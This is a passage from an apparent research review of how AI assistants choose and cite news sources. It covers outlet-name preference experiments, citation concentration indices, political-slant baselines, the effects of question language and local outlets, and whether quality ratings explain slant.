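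ChatGPT kept threats when it shortened a story, while the models in Long's experiment gave no special weight to hints of foul play when they chose between stories. These findings don't contradict each other, because the models and materials were different. The results may differ simply because choosing events is a different task from choosing facts. A test could settle this by giving one model the same cases for both tasks, asking it first to pick which cases to cover and then to summarise each in three sentences.

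None of these experiments tests the effect of closeness or elite countries. Long and colleagues held closeness constant, since every case on a list came from the imaginary editor's own city, and Hagar and colleagues stayed within one specialist beat. A fairly simple test would use pairs of reports on the same bus crash, with the same death toll, one set in France and the other in Malawi. Researchers could ask a model to choose five events for a news summary, sometimes mentioning that the user lives in Lyon or Lilongwe and sometimes giving no location. If the model chose the French crash over the Malawian one only for the user in Lyon, it would be applying closeness, as a local editor would. If it also did so for the user in Lilongwe, a preference for elite countries would be the better explanation. The version without a location may matter most, because it would show which country the model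 treats as home by default.

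## Preference for an outlet apart from its content

Source preference is an assistant's tendency to choose material because of the outlet it comes from, when the content is otherwise equal. Suppose Reuters and a local news site report the chlorine leak in Harwick with the same facts in equally clear prose, and an assistant cites Reuters in 80 out of 100 answers. If a researcher swaps the outlets' names and the assistant still cites whichever article carries the Reuters name in 80 out of 100 answers, it has a source preference. Here, "preference" means only a pattern in the assistant's choices, whether or not it wants anything.

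The 80 citations could also have other causes. The Reuters article might be better, in which case the citations would stay with the text after the outlet names were swapped. Reuters might come first in the search results, and reversing the order would reveal that. Or the assistant might favour the article's political slant, in which case hiding the names would change nothing. A count of citations can't separate these causes, because well-known outlets often rank high and write well too.

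### Why reporters rely on officials

Journalists also prefer certain sources, mostly people in office. The sociologist Herbert Gans watched journalists at work at CBS, NBC, *Newsweek* and *Time*, and reported in *Deciding What's News* (1979) that they chose sources largely to save effort. Reporters on deadline want information that needs little checking. Officials are easy to reach, have too much to lose if caught in an open lie, and hold positions that make their statements sound authoritative.

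Stuart Hall and colleagues were more critical in *Policing the Crisis* (1978), a study of British coverage of mugging. They called the police, judges and ministers "primary definers". Journalists turn to such people partly because newsrooms' own rules on impartiality favour accredited sources. The officials' first account then sets the terms of the argument, so even people who doubted that Britain had a mugging wave had to start by discussing it. The political scientist Lance Bennett proposed in 1990 that journalists "index" the range of opinion in their stories to the range among officials. If the main parties support a war, its critics mostly drop out of the coverage, however many there are.

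These theories concern the people a story quotes, while an assistant mostly chooses between outlets. Still, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found something close to the reporters' habit in 13 open-weight language models, which anyone can download. They showed each model two tables that disagreed on one detail about a fictional person, building or event, such as a date of birth, and asked it which was right. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how far the labels shifted the model's answer. Because the facts and sources were made up, no model could know the truth or recognise a name.

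Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. In the combined ranking, government came first and newspapers second. Most models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when they had that option, although they had no good grounds for preferring either answer. A careful reporter would have printed both dates and named the source of each.

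Repeating a claim could overturn this ranking. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and the government's table once, all 13 models switched to the social media user, even though the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. When two different users shared a single table, the models stuck with the government, which suggests that they responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources. This could matter for news, because many sites republish agency reports almost word for word. Ten search results may contain the same account five times, whereas Mr. Gates, the wire editor in White's study, threw duplicates away.

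### The same story under another name

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with the names of real outlets. The researchers generated 25 pairs of short news stories on topics such as a Chicago concert that ended early because of rain. The two stories in each pair reported the same thing in different words. The researchers put an outlet's name on each story, told the model to act as a news editor, and asked which story it would rather publish based on journalistic standards. They compared every outlet with every other equally often, so an outlet's score is the share of its comparisons that it won. A model that ignored the names would give every outlet about 50%.

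The larger models departed from 50% much more than the smallest ones. Models with strong preferences also ranked the outlets in similar orders, even when they came from different companies. The preferences were stronger for news outlets than for academic journals or online shops, which Khan and colleagues tested in the same way.

The preference depends partly on how the outlet's name is written. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the outlet appeared under its own name, but in only 53% when it appeared under its X handle, @apfactcheck. It would be more worrying if a model favored a stranger who had picked a handle that looks like a trusted outlet's name.

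Khan and colleagues also asked the models which of two outlets had higher standards, with no stories attached. These stated preferences were more extreme than the preferences revealed by the models' choices between stories, and how well the two matched varied widely. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour news accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but favoured those with more when it chose between stories. Schuster and colleagues found that in 38 of 195 comparisons a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one its choices revealed. An assistant's account of which outlets it trusts is therefore a weak guide to its choices.

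In the largest of these tests, Khan and colleagues used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, an American site that collects reports from the left, centre and right on the same story. For each event, the model saw one article from each side and picked one. The outlets' names were hidden, shown, or swapped between articles. Showing the names changed the choices substantially and strengthened a tendency to avoid right-leaning articles. When right-leaning articles carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets, the models still selected them. Smaller models again chose more evenly.

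The larger models' tilt towards left-leaning outlets may not be political, because the outlets also differ in other ways. In Khan and colleagues' main list, the left-leaning group includes the Associated Press, Bloomberg and NPR, and the right-leaning group includes Breitbart, Newsmax and the Epoch Times. A model with no politics that favoured outlets with large reporting staffs would show much the same tilt. As in Long's missing-person experiment, the model was also playing an editor, and the mention of journalistic standards gave it a reason to consider an outlet's reputation.

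### From picking an article to citing one

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, set a task closer to an assistant's ordinary work. They wrote 1,340 questions about events of 2024 and paired each with two short passages, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. The model had to answer the question and cite exactly one passage. Human raters checked 50 of the questions and found the two passages equally relevant in 94% of them. The result is an index:

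citation index = 100 × (left citations − right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations)

GPT-4o scored 9.15, a modest tilt that means about 54.6% of its citations went to the left-leaning outlet and 45.4% to the right-leaning one.

Dai and colleagues then removed the outlets' names, and in a further run swapped them. These runs make it possible to separate the effect of the text from that of the name. If the two effects add up, the index is text plus name with true names, and text minus name with swapped names. Half the sum of the two figures is then the effect of the text, and half the difference is the effect of the name.

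| Model | True names | Names removed | Names swapped | Due to text | Due to name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 | 3.7 | 7.0 |

The run without names provides a check on this arithmetic because only the text can affect its results, which are within a point of the "due to text" column for every model. The claim in the paper's title holds for four of the five models. The exception is GPT-4o, where the text mattered nearly twice as much as the name and the index still leaned left after the swap.

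The text's share could reflect agreement with a slant or simply better writing. Dai and colleagues doubt that slant explains much, because the models could hardly detect it. GPT-4o identified an article's leaning 64% of the time from the text alone, when guessing would give 50%, and 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone. But each article's label came from the AllSides rating of its whole outlet, so the name nearly determines the label, and even a neutral jobs report from Fox Business counts as right-leaning.

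Search rank doesn't explain the tilt either. Six standard retrieval methods ranked the same passages almost evenly, with indices between −2.8 and 1.6. The wording of the question had more effect than the outlets' names. GPT-4o's citation index rose to 24.4 when the researchers had it write the questions from the left-leaning passage alone, and fell to −6.7 when it wrote them from the right-leaning passage. A user who phrases a question in one side's terms may therefore get that side's sources, regardless of any preference the model has between outlets.

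Because each model had to cite a single passage, the experiment can't show how often an assistant would cite both if allowed. A small preference may disappear when an answer can cite three sources, or it may determine which one comes first.

### Newer models doing their own searches

Khan's and Dai's experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and the researchers decided what the models saw. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and let them search the web themselves. Its measurements are the most careful available, but it covers shopping, hotels and scholarly papers rather than news, so it applies to news only by analogy.

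The models handled 4,822 requests, such as one for a budget hotel in a certain city. For each, a model wrote a query, received up to ten results, and selected any number of them. Because results from different sites differ in quality, Song and colleagues compared only results that came from different sites and met exactly the same user requirements. A separate model, which saw neither the sites' names nor their addresses, marked which requirements each result met.

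They also had to rule out the effect of position, so they rotated each list one place at a time and ran the model again. Over ten runs, every result in a list of ten appeared once in each position. For each matched pair, they then compared how results A and B did in the same position, such as third place. They scored each comparison 1 if the model selected only A, −1 if it selected only B, and 0 (a tie) if it selected both or neither.

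Averaging these outcomes would flatter any site that mostly met unpopular rivals, much as a weak fixture list flatters a football team. Song and colleagues therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors who haven't all played one another. It gives each site a rating β and predicts results from the difference between two ratings, as the formula for preference training does with answers. In the version with ties, the chances for sites s and t are in these proportions:

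only s : only t : tie = e^β(s) : e^β(t) : ν × e^((β(s) + β(t)) ÷ 2)

The tie parameter ν is larger when ties are more common. The researchers set the average site's rating at 0 and defined a site's preference score as its chance of being the only one selected against that average site, minus the average site's chance:

preference score = (e^β − 1) ÷ (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2))

If a site has a rating of 0.4 and the tie parameter is 1, the weights are 1.49 for the site, 1 for the average site and 1.22 for a tie, which add up to 3.71. The model selects only this site in 40% of comparisons and only the average site in 27%, and the other 33% are ties. The preference score is the difference between the first two percentages, about 13 percentage points. With a tie parameter of 5, the same rating would give a score of less than 6 points, because most comparisons would be ties.

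All 12 models preferred some sites and avoided others in all three areas. Among the most common sites, the median score was +15 points for those a model preferred and −18 for those it avoided. The models mostly agreed with one another, even in less obvious cases. For example, ten of the 12 preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, which offers similar services. For scholarly papers, every model preferred arXiv, a free archive of research papers, and avoided the blogging site Medium.

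Song and colleagues then tested whether site preference could lead the model to choose a worse result over a better one. They took pairs in which one result met every requirement the other did and one more, and looked at the cases where the model selected just one of the two. The inversion rate is the share of these cases in which the model chose the worse result. When both sites were neutral, the median rate was 19%. The rate was 68% when the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, and 2% when the sites were swapped.

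The 68% may overstate the problem, because some of the inversions could be good judgement about qualities that the checklist of requirements missed. For hotels, Facebook and YouTube were among the sites that models avoided most. A video that mentions the right district and a free breakfast may meet the same requirements as a hotel's own page but be less useful to someone who wants a room.

In the relabelling experiment, better content can't explain the preference, because the content didn't change. Song and colleagues masked the sites' names in the text and changed only the web address under each result. The same text appeared once with a preferred address and once with an avoided one, in both orders. Depending on the model, the preferred address raised selection rates by 9 to 21 percentage points for papers, 19 to 65 for shopping and 3 to 24 for hotels. For a few models, the increase for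 hotels was too small or too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

The shares "due to name" in Dai's experiment are on the same scale and run from only 3 to 7 points. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that newer models are more swayed by names, because Song and colleagues deliberately paired each model's favoured sites with the ones it avoided. In Dai's data, a left-leaning outlet might be *Vox* in one pair and CNN in the next, and averaging over a political camp hides strong preferences for single outlets.

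### Telling the model to ignore the name

Telling models not to favour particular outlets has worked poorly in tests. In the AllSides test, Khan and colleagues added an instruction not to favour any news source. It had little effect, and for some models it increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Dai and colleagues asked for unbiased answers and citations, and in another version had the model analyse each passage for political bias before answering. The tilt grew in nearly all cases. This may be because a model that associates certain outlets with good standards selects those same outlets when told to be fair.

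More specific instructions gave mixed results in Song and colleagues' shopping test. They told five models that the web address had nothing to do with the price, and the preferred shop's selection rate moved by about one point at most. When they then told the models that the other shop was usually cheap, the rate fell by 7 to 23 points. But that instruction counters one assumption with another, and the person writing it has to know which shop the model prefers. In news, it would mean telling an assistant that a newspaper it avoids is usually accurate, whether or not that's true.

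*Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results from prompts tuned by software. The researchers built a measure of how strongly an outlet's name sways a model, then used it to search automatically for prompts that reduce the effect, and found some that worked. Their tests covered judging an article's political leaning and summarising news, and bias in choosing between sources may be harder to correct. A general request for neutrality seems nearly useless, but an instruction tested against a measure of the problem might help.

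Developers could also delete outlets' names before the model sees the articles. This reduced the preference in an experiment by Dai and colleagues, but they advise against it because names help a model tell established journalism from unreliable sites. If they are right, some source preference is worth keeping.

### When a name is good evidence

The best defence of preferring some outlets to others is that an outlet's record is evidence about claims nobody can check at the time. Suppose one outlet reports that the siren in Harwick sounded 50 minutes after the leak, and another reports 15. The first gets such details right 90% of the time and the second 60%. If their errors are independent and exactly one of them is right, the odds in favour of the first are (0.9 × 0.4) to (0.1 × 0.6), or six to one. An assistant that ignored the outlets' names would lose this evidence. The reporters Gans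 studied reasoned similarly when they called an official they had found reliable before.

The strength of the defence depends on whether the two sources make conflicting claims. It suits Schuster's experiment, where the tables conflicted and a model had only the source's name to judge them by. It's much weaker for Khan's paired stories, which made the same claims and so were equally true or false, whichever outlet had the better record. An editor might still prefer to send readers to an outlet that corrects its mistakes, but that isn't a reason to believe its story over the other.

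A source's record of accuracy also applies only to certain subjects. The water company in Harwick probably knows better than anyone how much chlorine escaped, but it has a strong reason to understate the delay before the siren. Hall complained about primary definers partly because newsrooms extend an institution's authority from matters it knows about to matters in which it has a stake. Models adjust to the subject in some areas. Khan and colleagues found that the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons for medical papers and 19% for computer vision papers. The adjustment was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover a wide range of subjects.

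A preference based on evidence should shrink when better evidence arrives. Song and colleagues tested this in the shopping experiment. Many listings gave no price, and some models inferred it from the shop's reputation, reasoning for instance that Walmart is usually cheap. When the researchers added the same acceptable price to both listings, all five models chose the preferred shop less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points, so they had been using the name partly as a stand-in for the price. They still chose the preferred shop 59% to 94% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from indifference. Delivery and returns remained unknown, so the remaining preference isn't all prejudice, but price seems to explain little of the preference in the model that still chose its preferred shop 94% of the time.

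The strength of a preference doesn't settle the matter either. If one outlet is right in 60% of disputes and its rival in 40%, and an assistant has nothing else to go on and must choose, it will be right most often by choosing the first outlet every time. A lopsided record of choices can therefore come from a small but real difference in reliability. (An assistant that can report both accounts has less excuse.)

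Relying on outlets' names is reasonable rather than prejudiced if the names make the assistant more accurate. A researcher could collect 400 disputes between outlets that a court or an inquiry later settled, and have an assistant choose between the original reports with the names hidden and again with the names shown. If it picks the correct report 220 times without names and 280 times with them, the names help it choose. If the names change 150 of its choices and it still gets 220 right, it's following reputations that don't help it judge these disputes. The researcher should also compare outlets with equal records, such as a local paper and a national one that were each right in 70% of their disputes. If the assistant consistently favours the national paper, it's responding to the paper's fame.

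Neither Khan's nor Dai's experiment can answer this question, because AllSides rates outlets by their politics, not their accuracy. The 3,855 events could still be a starting point if someone checked where the articles covering them contradicted each other and which turned out to be correct.

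## Concentrated and slanted citations, and the baselines used to judge them

Relabelling experiments can show that an assistant favours an outlet's name, but not how often its users see that outlet. Researchers measure that by collecting many answers and counting the citations. Whatever the cause, citations are concentrated when a few outlets get most of them, and slanted when outlets on one political side get more of them than a chosen baseline would give that side.

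Researchers can measure concentration from citation counts alone. To measure slant, they also need a political rating for every outlet and a baseline, and changing either can reverse the result.

### The Gini index

The usual measure of concentration is the Gini index, which economists use for incomes. It is the average gap between two outlets' citation counts, divided by twice the average count:

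G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of outlets cited, xᵢ is the citation count for outlet i, and x̄ is the average count. Suppose an assistant cites four outlets 7, 1, 1 and 1 times, an average of 2.5. The top outlet differs from each of the other three by 6, and the formula counts every pair twice, so the differences add up to 36. Dividing by 2 × 16 × 2.5 = 80 gives 0.45. Four equal counts would give 0.

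The Gini index leaves out any outlet that the assistant never cites, which can make it misleading. An assistant that cites only four outlets, 7 times each, scores 0, meaning perfect equality. If it then cites 12 more outlets once each, its users see more variety and the top four's share of citations falls from 100% to 70%, but its Gini index rises to 0.45.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition regulators use, moves the other way in this example. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares, and dividing 10,000 by it gives the number of equal-sized outlets that would be just as concentrated. That number rises from 4 to 7.7.

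### What people's own questions brought up

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 24,069 conversations from Search Arena, a website where people put their own questions to two AI systems and can vote for the better answer. The conversations date from March to May 2025, so the models are now old. The models include versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Perplexity's Sonar. Of the 366,087 citations in their answers, only 9% point to news outlets, and the figures below cover just those citations.

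| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Share of the 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Different news outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Left-leaning citations | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Centre citations | 85.2% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| Right-leaning citations | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

(Yang's text gives Google and Perplexity each other's centre share, but the columns add up to about 100 only this way round.)

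OpenAI's models were the most concentrated on both measures. Reuters got 22.8% of their news citations and the Associated Press another 12.2%. Perplexity's top 20 outlets had a smaller share of its citations than Google's did, but its Gini index was higher because it cited many outlets once or twice, as in the example with 12 extra outlets.

The political ratings are based on sharing by more than 1.5 million American Twitter users whose accounts other researchers had matched to voter records. An outlet scores −1 if Democrats do nearly all the sharing and +1 if Republicans do. Yang classes outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning, and concludes that the citations show a pronounced liberal bias.

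The centre category is very wide, including Reuters, CNN, *The Guardian*, the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Daily Mail*. Some of the left-leaning classifications are odd too. The Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC both count as left-leaning, presumably because the Americans who share foreign sites are mostly Democrats. Those two sites make up 2.8 of Perplexity's 23.6 points.

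### A comparison with Google News

Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) wrote their own questions for *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*. Every day for a week in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest English-language articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and US tariffs. They looked up the same topics on Google News as a baseline.

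Google News showed an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic, compared with 15.2 for Gemini, 13.1 for Claude and 11.1 for GPT-4o mini, although the gap between Gemini and Google News is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o mini was also the only model whose Gini index was significantly higher than Google News's. So in both audits, OpenAI's models of that period relied on unusually few outlets.

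Minici and colleagues measured slant on the seven-point scale of Media Bias/Fact Check, an American rating site. GPT-4o mini and Claude chose outlets further to the right than Google News did, and Gemini chose outlets slightly further to the left. Telling the models that the reader was rich or poor, young or old, male or female, or left-wing or right-wing made no significant difference.

### One company's models, two verdicts

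OpenAI's models cite almost no right-leaning outlets in Yang's data, but in Minici's data an OpenAI model is to the right of Google News. The age of the models can't explain the difference, since Yang's data include a version of GPT-4o mini and both datasets cover part of May 2025.

The results are compatible because the baselines differ. On a seven-point scale from −3 to +3, a left-centre outlet scores −1, a centre outlet 0 and a right-centre outlet +1. Suppose Google News returns 50 left-centre, 40 centre and 10 right-centre articles, for an average of −0.4, and an assistant returns 20 left-centre and 80 centre articles, for an average of −0.2. The assistant's average is to the right of Google News's, even though it returned no articles from right-leaning outlets.

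Assistants may well cite outlets further to the right than Google News does without the difference showing up in Yang's three categories. Minici and colleagues found that Google News gave the *New York Times* and *The Guardian* more prominence than the assistants did. Most raters place both papers to the left of Reuters, so an assistant that cites Reuters instead moves to the right on a fine scale. Yang's categories put all three outlets in the centre.

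The questions differ as well. People in Yang's data mostly asked about topics such as AI models, share prices, diet and sport, which lead to sites like TechRadar and ESPN, while about half of Minici's topics came from a list of controversial issues. Minici's instructions also allowed only articles in English, which rules out most of what *El País* and *Le Monde* publish. Yang's ratings class both papers as left-leaning, and together they received 3.3% of the OpenAI models' news citations. Without those citations, the left-leaning share would fall from 14.5% to 11.6%.

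Nobody has worked out how much each difference contributes. Scoring both sets of citations with both sets of ratings would give part of the answer without new queries. If GPT-4o mini were still to the right of Google News on the voter-based scores, the choice of rating would matter less than the baseline and the questions.

### Audits from 2026

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) used web traffic as the baseline. For up to 76 countries, it compared each news outlet's share of visits with its share of citations in AI answers to common search questions. In the median country, Gemini's citations were 2.08 times as concentrated as traffic, as measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. The ratio was 1.60 for Microsoft's Copilot, 1.57 for Google's AI Overviews, 1.35 for ChatGPT and 1.23 for Grok. Grouping outlets by owner lowered the ratios, but they all stayed above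 1.

The assistants do more than amplify outlets that are already popular. The most-cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries, and the assistants' rankings of outlets were more alike than their shared link with traffic would predict. Carragher notes that some extra concentration may be unavoidable because an answer can cite only a few sources. The questions were also in English and weighted towards the United States, which probably narrows the choice of outlets in countries that publish mostly in other languages.

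Carragher's ranking of the companies differs from Yang's, in which OpenAI's models had the most concentrated citations and Google's had the lowest Gini index. Carragher tested newer models but also used a different index and different questions, so the change isn't good evidence that ChatGPT has broadened its sources.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) seems to find the opposite. It compares Gemini and AI Overviews with ordinary Google results and concludes that generative search will help niche sites at the expense of popular ones. But its baseline is search results, whereas Carragher's is visits, and it isn't limited to news. An assistant could easily send people to lesser-known hotels and shops while relying on fewer newspapers.

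The most detailed recent study of one country is the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* for Hungary, published in August 2026. Its researchers put 20 questions to the free versions of ten assistants in English and Hungarian, each in about 8,000 phrasings, and archived about 320,000 answers. In the sample they coded, the European Union's websites got 4.7% of citations, Reuters 3.7% and Wikipedia 2.7%. Telex, the highest-ranked Hungarian newsroom, came fourth with 2.4%. The researchers say "nothing here is concentrated", since sources outside the top 15 got 73.2% of the citations.

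That low figure partly results from pooling the assistants' citations. If one assistant cited only Reuters and another only Telex, each one's citations would be as concentrated as possible, but the pooled count would look evenly split. ChatGPT's own figures for Hungary are much higher, with 16.2% of citations going to EU sites and 14.5% to Reuters. Mistral's assistant named 518 different sources to ChatGPT's 138, but it linked only 12% of its source mentions, so most of them were hard for a user to follow up.

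A company's assistant may favor different kinds of sources in different countries. EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub* describes a German study of 675 queries in which ChatGPT and Perplexity drew mainly on journalism, while Claude, Gemini and AI Overviews relied more on government and civil society sites. In Hungary, ChatGPT was the one of the ten that relied most on institutional sources.

### Local news and the language of the question

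In the Hungarian study, the country's own Hungarian-language newsrooms got 20.3% of the citations when the questions were in Hungarian, but only 3.7% when the same questions were in English. The share going to English-language titles about Hungary, such as *Daily News Hungary*, rose from 2.2% to 7.5%, about twice the Hungarian-language newsrooms' share. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* for Romania found a similar shift from local newsrooms towards international institutions and English-language explainers.

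An assistant can summarise a Hungarian article in English, so the language of the question doesn't have to decide whose reporting the answer uses, even if people who ask in English want sources they can read. Foreign correspondents and officials preparing briefings would lose most from the current pattern of citations, since the newsrooms that break Hungarian stories hardly appear in it.

Asking in another language doesn't always bring up local journalism either. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six chatbots in February 2026 on questions from the BBC's news services in six languages, in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Accuracy was also lowest in Hindi, at 79% compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages, which Suzgun and colleagues attribute mainly to English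 pages that report different details. Karlstad University's *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News* describes an earlier example, in which researchers asked Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in five languages. According to Yang, Copilot relied heavily on British and American sources in all of them.

For some countries, AI assistants cite more state media when asked in the local language. Carragher compared questions in a country's own language with questions in English, counting only citations to that country's outlets. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of these citations in the local language and 6.0% in English, with Russia and China accounting for most of the difference. Switching to the local language may therefore give a user more independent journalism about Hungary but more government media about Russia.

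Local outlets can be at a disadvantage even when they publish in the same language as international ones. The University of Sydney's *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (2026) reports that Timothy Koskie found Copilot's news summaries favoured international outlets over Australian ones. *AI platforms favour global media over Australian outlets, Sydney Uni study finds* (Birmingham, 2026) reports that the data are from 2024 and cover 434 summaries. Only about a fifth of them featured Australian media, although Copilot's location was set to Australia.

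*Location, Location, Generation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT uses the location stated in the request, while Gemini uses the location of the network the request comes from. A researcher in Berlin who sets the location to Sydney will therefore get ChatGPT's answers for Sydney and Gemini's for Germany, and may wrongly attribute the difference to how the assistants choose sources. The Hungarian researchers reduced this risk by sending their requests through 30 internet addresses inside and outside Hungary.

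### Five baselines

Suppose that after the chlorine leak in Harwick, the region votes on taking the water company into public ownership. An assistant answers many questions about the vote, and 50% of its citations go to left-leaning outlets, 40% to centre outlets and 10% to right-leaning ones. Whether that counts as biased depends on what the right-leaning share should have been. The expected shares below are invented.

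| Baseline | Expected right-leaning share | Verdict on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| What was published | 20% | Half the expected share |
| What experts rate reliable | 10% | No slant |
| Equal shares for each side | 30% | A third of the expected share |
| What users want, judged by readership | 25% | Two-fifths of the expected share |
| What happened | None | No verdict from citations alone |

Actual events are the baseline that matters most for whether users end up misinformed, but they can be used to check only an answer's facts, not its choice of outlets. An answer that cites only left-leaning papers might still get the leak, the fine and the company's debts right. Soroka's gate ratio works with this baseline when someone keeps an independent count of events, but few political arguments have such a count.

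Comparing an assistant's citations with published coverage separates the assistant's choices from the newsrooms'. But this baseline favors sites that publish more, so a site that publishes 50 rewrites of one agency report would be expected to receive 50 times as many citations as a site that publishes one. Minici's comparison with Google News avoids this problem only by using another gatekeeper's selection as the standard. The choice of product also matters a good deal, even within one company. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the research, cites a comparison of Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini on 11,500 queries. Their lists of pages had an overlap of 0.11 to 0.18, on a scale where 1 means identical lists.

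Yang's phrase "liberal bias" implies a baseline of equal shares, since the study contains no other. That baseline suits questions about values, where neither side has a better claim to the space, but it suits factual questions less well because one side may have weaker evidence. Using it also requires deciding what the sides are. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, studied a planned Icelandic service for questions about the European Union before a referendum. They rated outlets both from left to right and from nationalist to internationalist, because the second division is more relevant to a vote on Europe.

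Users' wishes are hard to observe, so researchers substitute what people already read. Carragher used traffic, and Einarsson and colleagues compared the audiences of the cited outlets with the Icelandic population. But search engines and habit partly shape what people read. In Britain the BBC has 40% of the news traffic that Carragher could assign to an owner, so if an assistant's citations matched readership perfectly, they would be highly concentrated. Readership is also a poor guide to what any one user wants. Someone who asks for the best case against public ownership will be badly served by an answer that gives right-leaning outlets 10% of its citations, or even 30%.

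The Icelandic study also shows that the same baseline can give different results for nominally the same system. In the first run, which used Google's Gemini models, the cited outlets' audiences leaned right of the population by 0.17, where 0 is a perfect match. The system never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. Einarsson and colleagues ran the same 287 questions again a few days later, with a nearly identical prompt but a different citation format. The lean disappeared (−0.01), and the system cited RÚV 50 times. Minici and colleagues got more stable results from GPT-4o mini, with a median overlap of 0.8 between the lists of pages, but they repeated identical requests, which is a much weaker test than changing a detail that nobody expected to matter.

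Published coverage is the best of the five baselines for finding out what an assistant adds to the news it draws on, provided the researcher removes duplicates. But researchers can't use it to tell whether those additions are an improvement. People who defend a slanted set of citations usually claim they are, because the assistant has picked the better outlets.

### Does selecting for quality explain the slant?

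The defence is logically sound. Suppose 80 of 100 left-leaning outlets meet a reasonable standard of accuracy, but only 40 of 100 right-leaning outlets do. An assistant that ignores politics and cites each outlet that meets the standard equally often will cite left-leaning outlets twice as often as right-leaning ones.

Some evidence supports it. By the quality ratings Yang used, high-quality outlets got 96.2% of news citations from OpenAI's models, 92.2% from Google's and 89.7% from Perplexity's. In the reverse case, from Iceland, five experts flagged at least one source, usually as untrustworthy or irrelevant, in 35% of the web-search answers they checked. The outlet flagged most often was Útvarp Saga, whose audience leans right and nationalist. Weak sources and right-leaning sources overlapped in these answers, so stricter selection would have moved the citations to the left.

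The comparison between companies fits less well. In Yang's data, OpenAI's models cited the highest-quality outlets but had the lowest shares of both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Minici and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini chose outlets that were more factual and more right-leaning than those in Google News. In both cases, selecting for quality seems to have moved citations towards the centre, mostly to news agencies.

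The size of the imbalance is also hard to explain by quality alone. OpenAI's models cited left-leaning outlets about 48 times as often as right-leaning ones, far more than two to one. But that ratio rests on only about 23 right-leaning citations, and Yang's categories inflate it. Yang counts the *Wall Street Journal*, a highly rated paper with a conservative opinion section, as centre because its audience is mixed, so the right-leaning category lacks one of the outlets most likely to pass a quality test. A fairer test would compare outlets with the same quality score. If an assistant cited highly rated right-leaning outlets less than equally rated left-leaning ones on the same stories, quality couldn't be the reason.

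Such a test depends on who does the rating. Yang's quality scores combine several raters, including the company NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and professional fact-checkers. The researchers who combined them reported in 2023 that the raters largely agree, but they could still share the same errors, perhaps about Indian outlets. The address indiatimes.com, which hosts the *Times of India*, counts as low quality, and Google's models cited it more than any other news site. After adjusting for the question and the model, Yang found that the low-quality share of news citations was 9.8 points higher for users in India than for Americans. The data can't show whether the assistants serve Indians worse or the raters misjudge Indian outlets.

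Raters can also disagree about the same assistant. In Minici's audit, Media Bias/Fact Check's scores put Claude slightly below Google News for factual reliability, while a list maintained by Wikipedia's editors put it above. One likely reason is that Media Bias/Fact Check had ratings for about 4,700 of the 5,446 results, while Wikipedia's editors had ratings for only about 3,050. Claude also returned unusually many official and campaign sites, such as those of the White House and the American Civil Liberties Union, so its score depends heavily on whether a rater includes such sites and how it grades them.

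The hardest disputes are about what quality means. In the Hungarian study, assistants gave 407 warnings about particular sources, and the public broadcaster received the most. The warnings mostly concerned ownership, state advertising and closeness to the government of Viktor Orbán, which lost power in April 2026, and almost none mentioned a false story. Ownership is reasonable to consider, since an owner can keep a story out of a paper without printing anything untrue. But where a government controls much of the press, marking down its outlets also marks down one political side, and very few of the warnings were about that government's critics. The warnings may also be out of date now that the public broadcaster is under new management.

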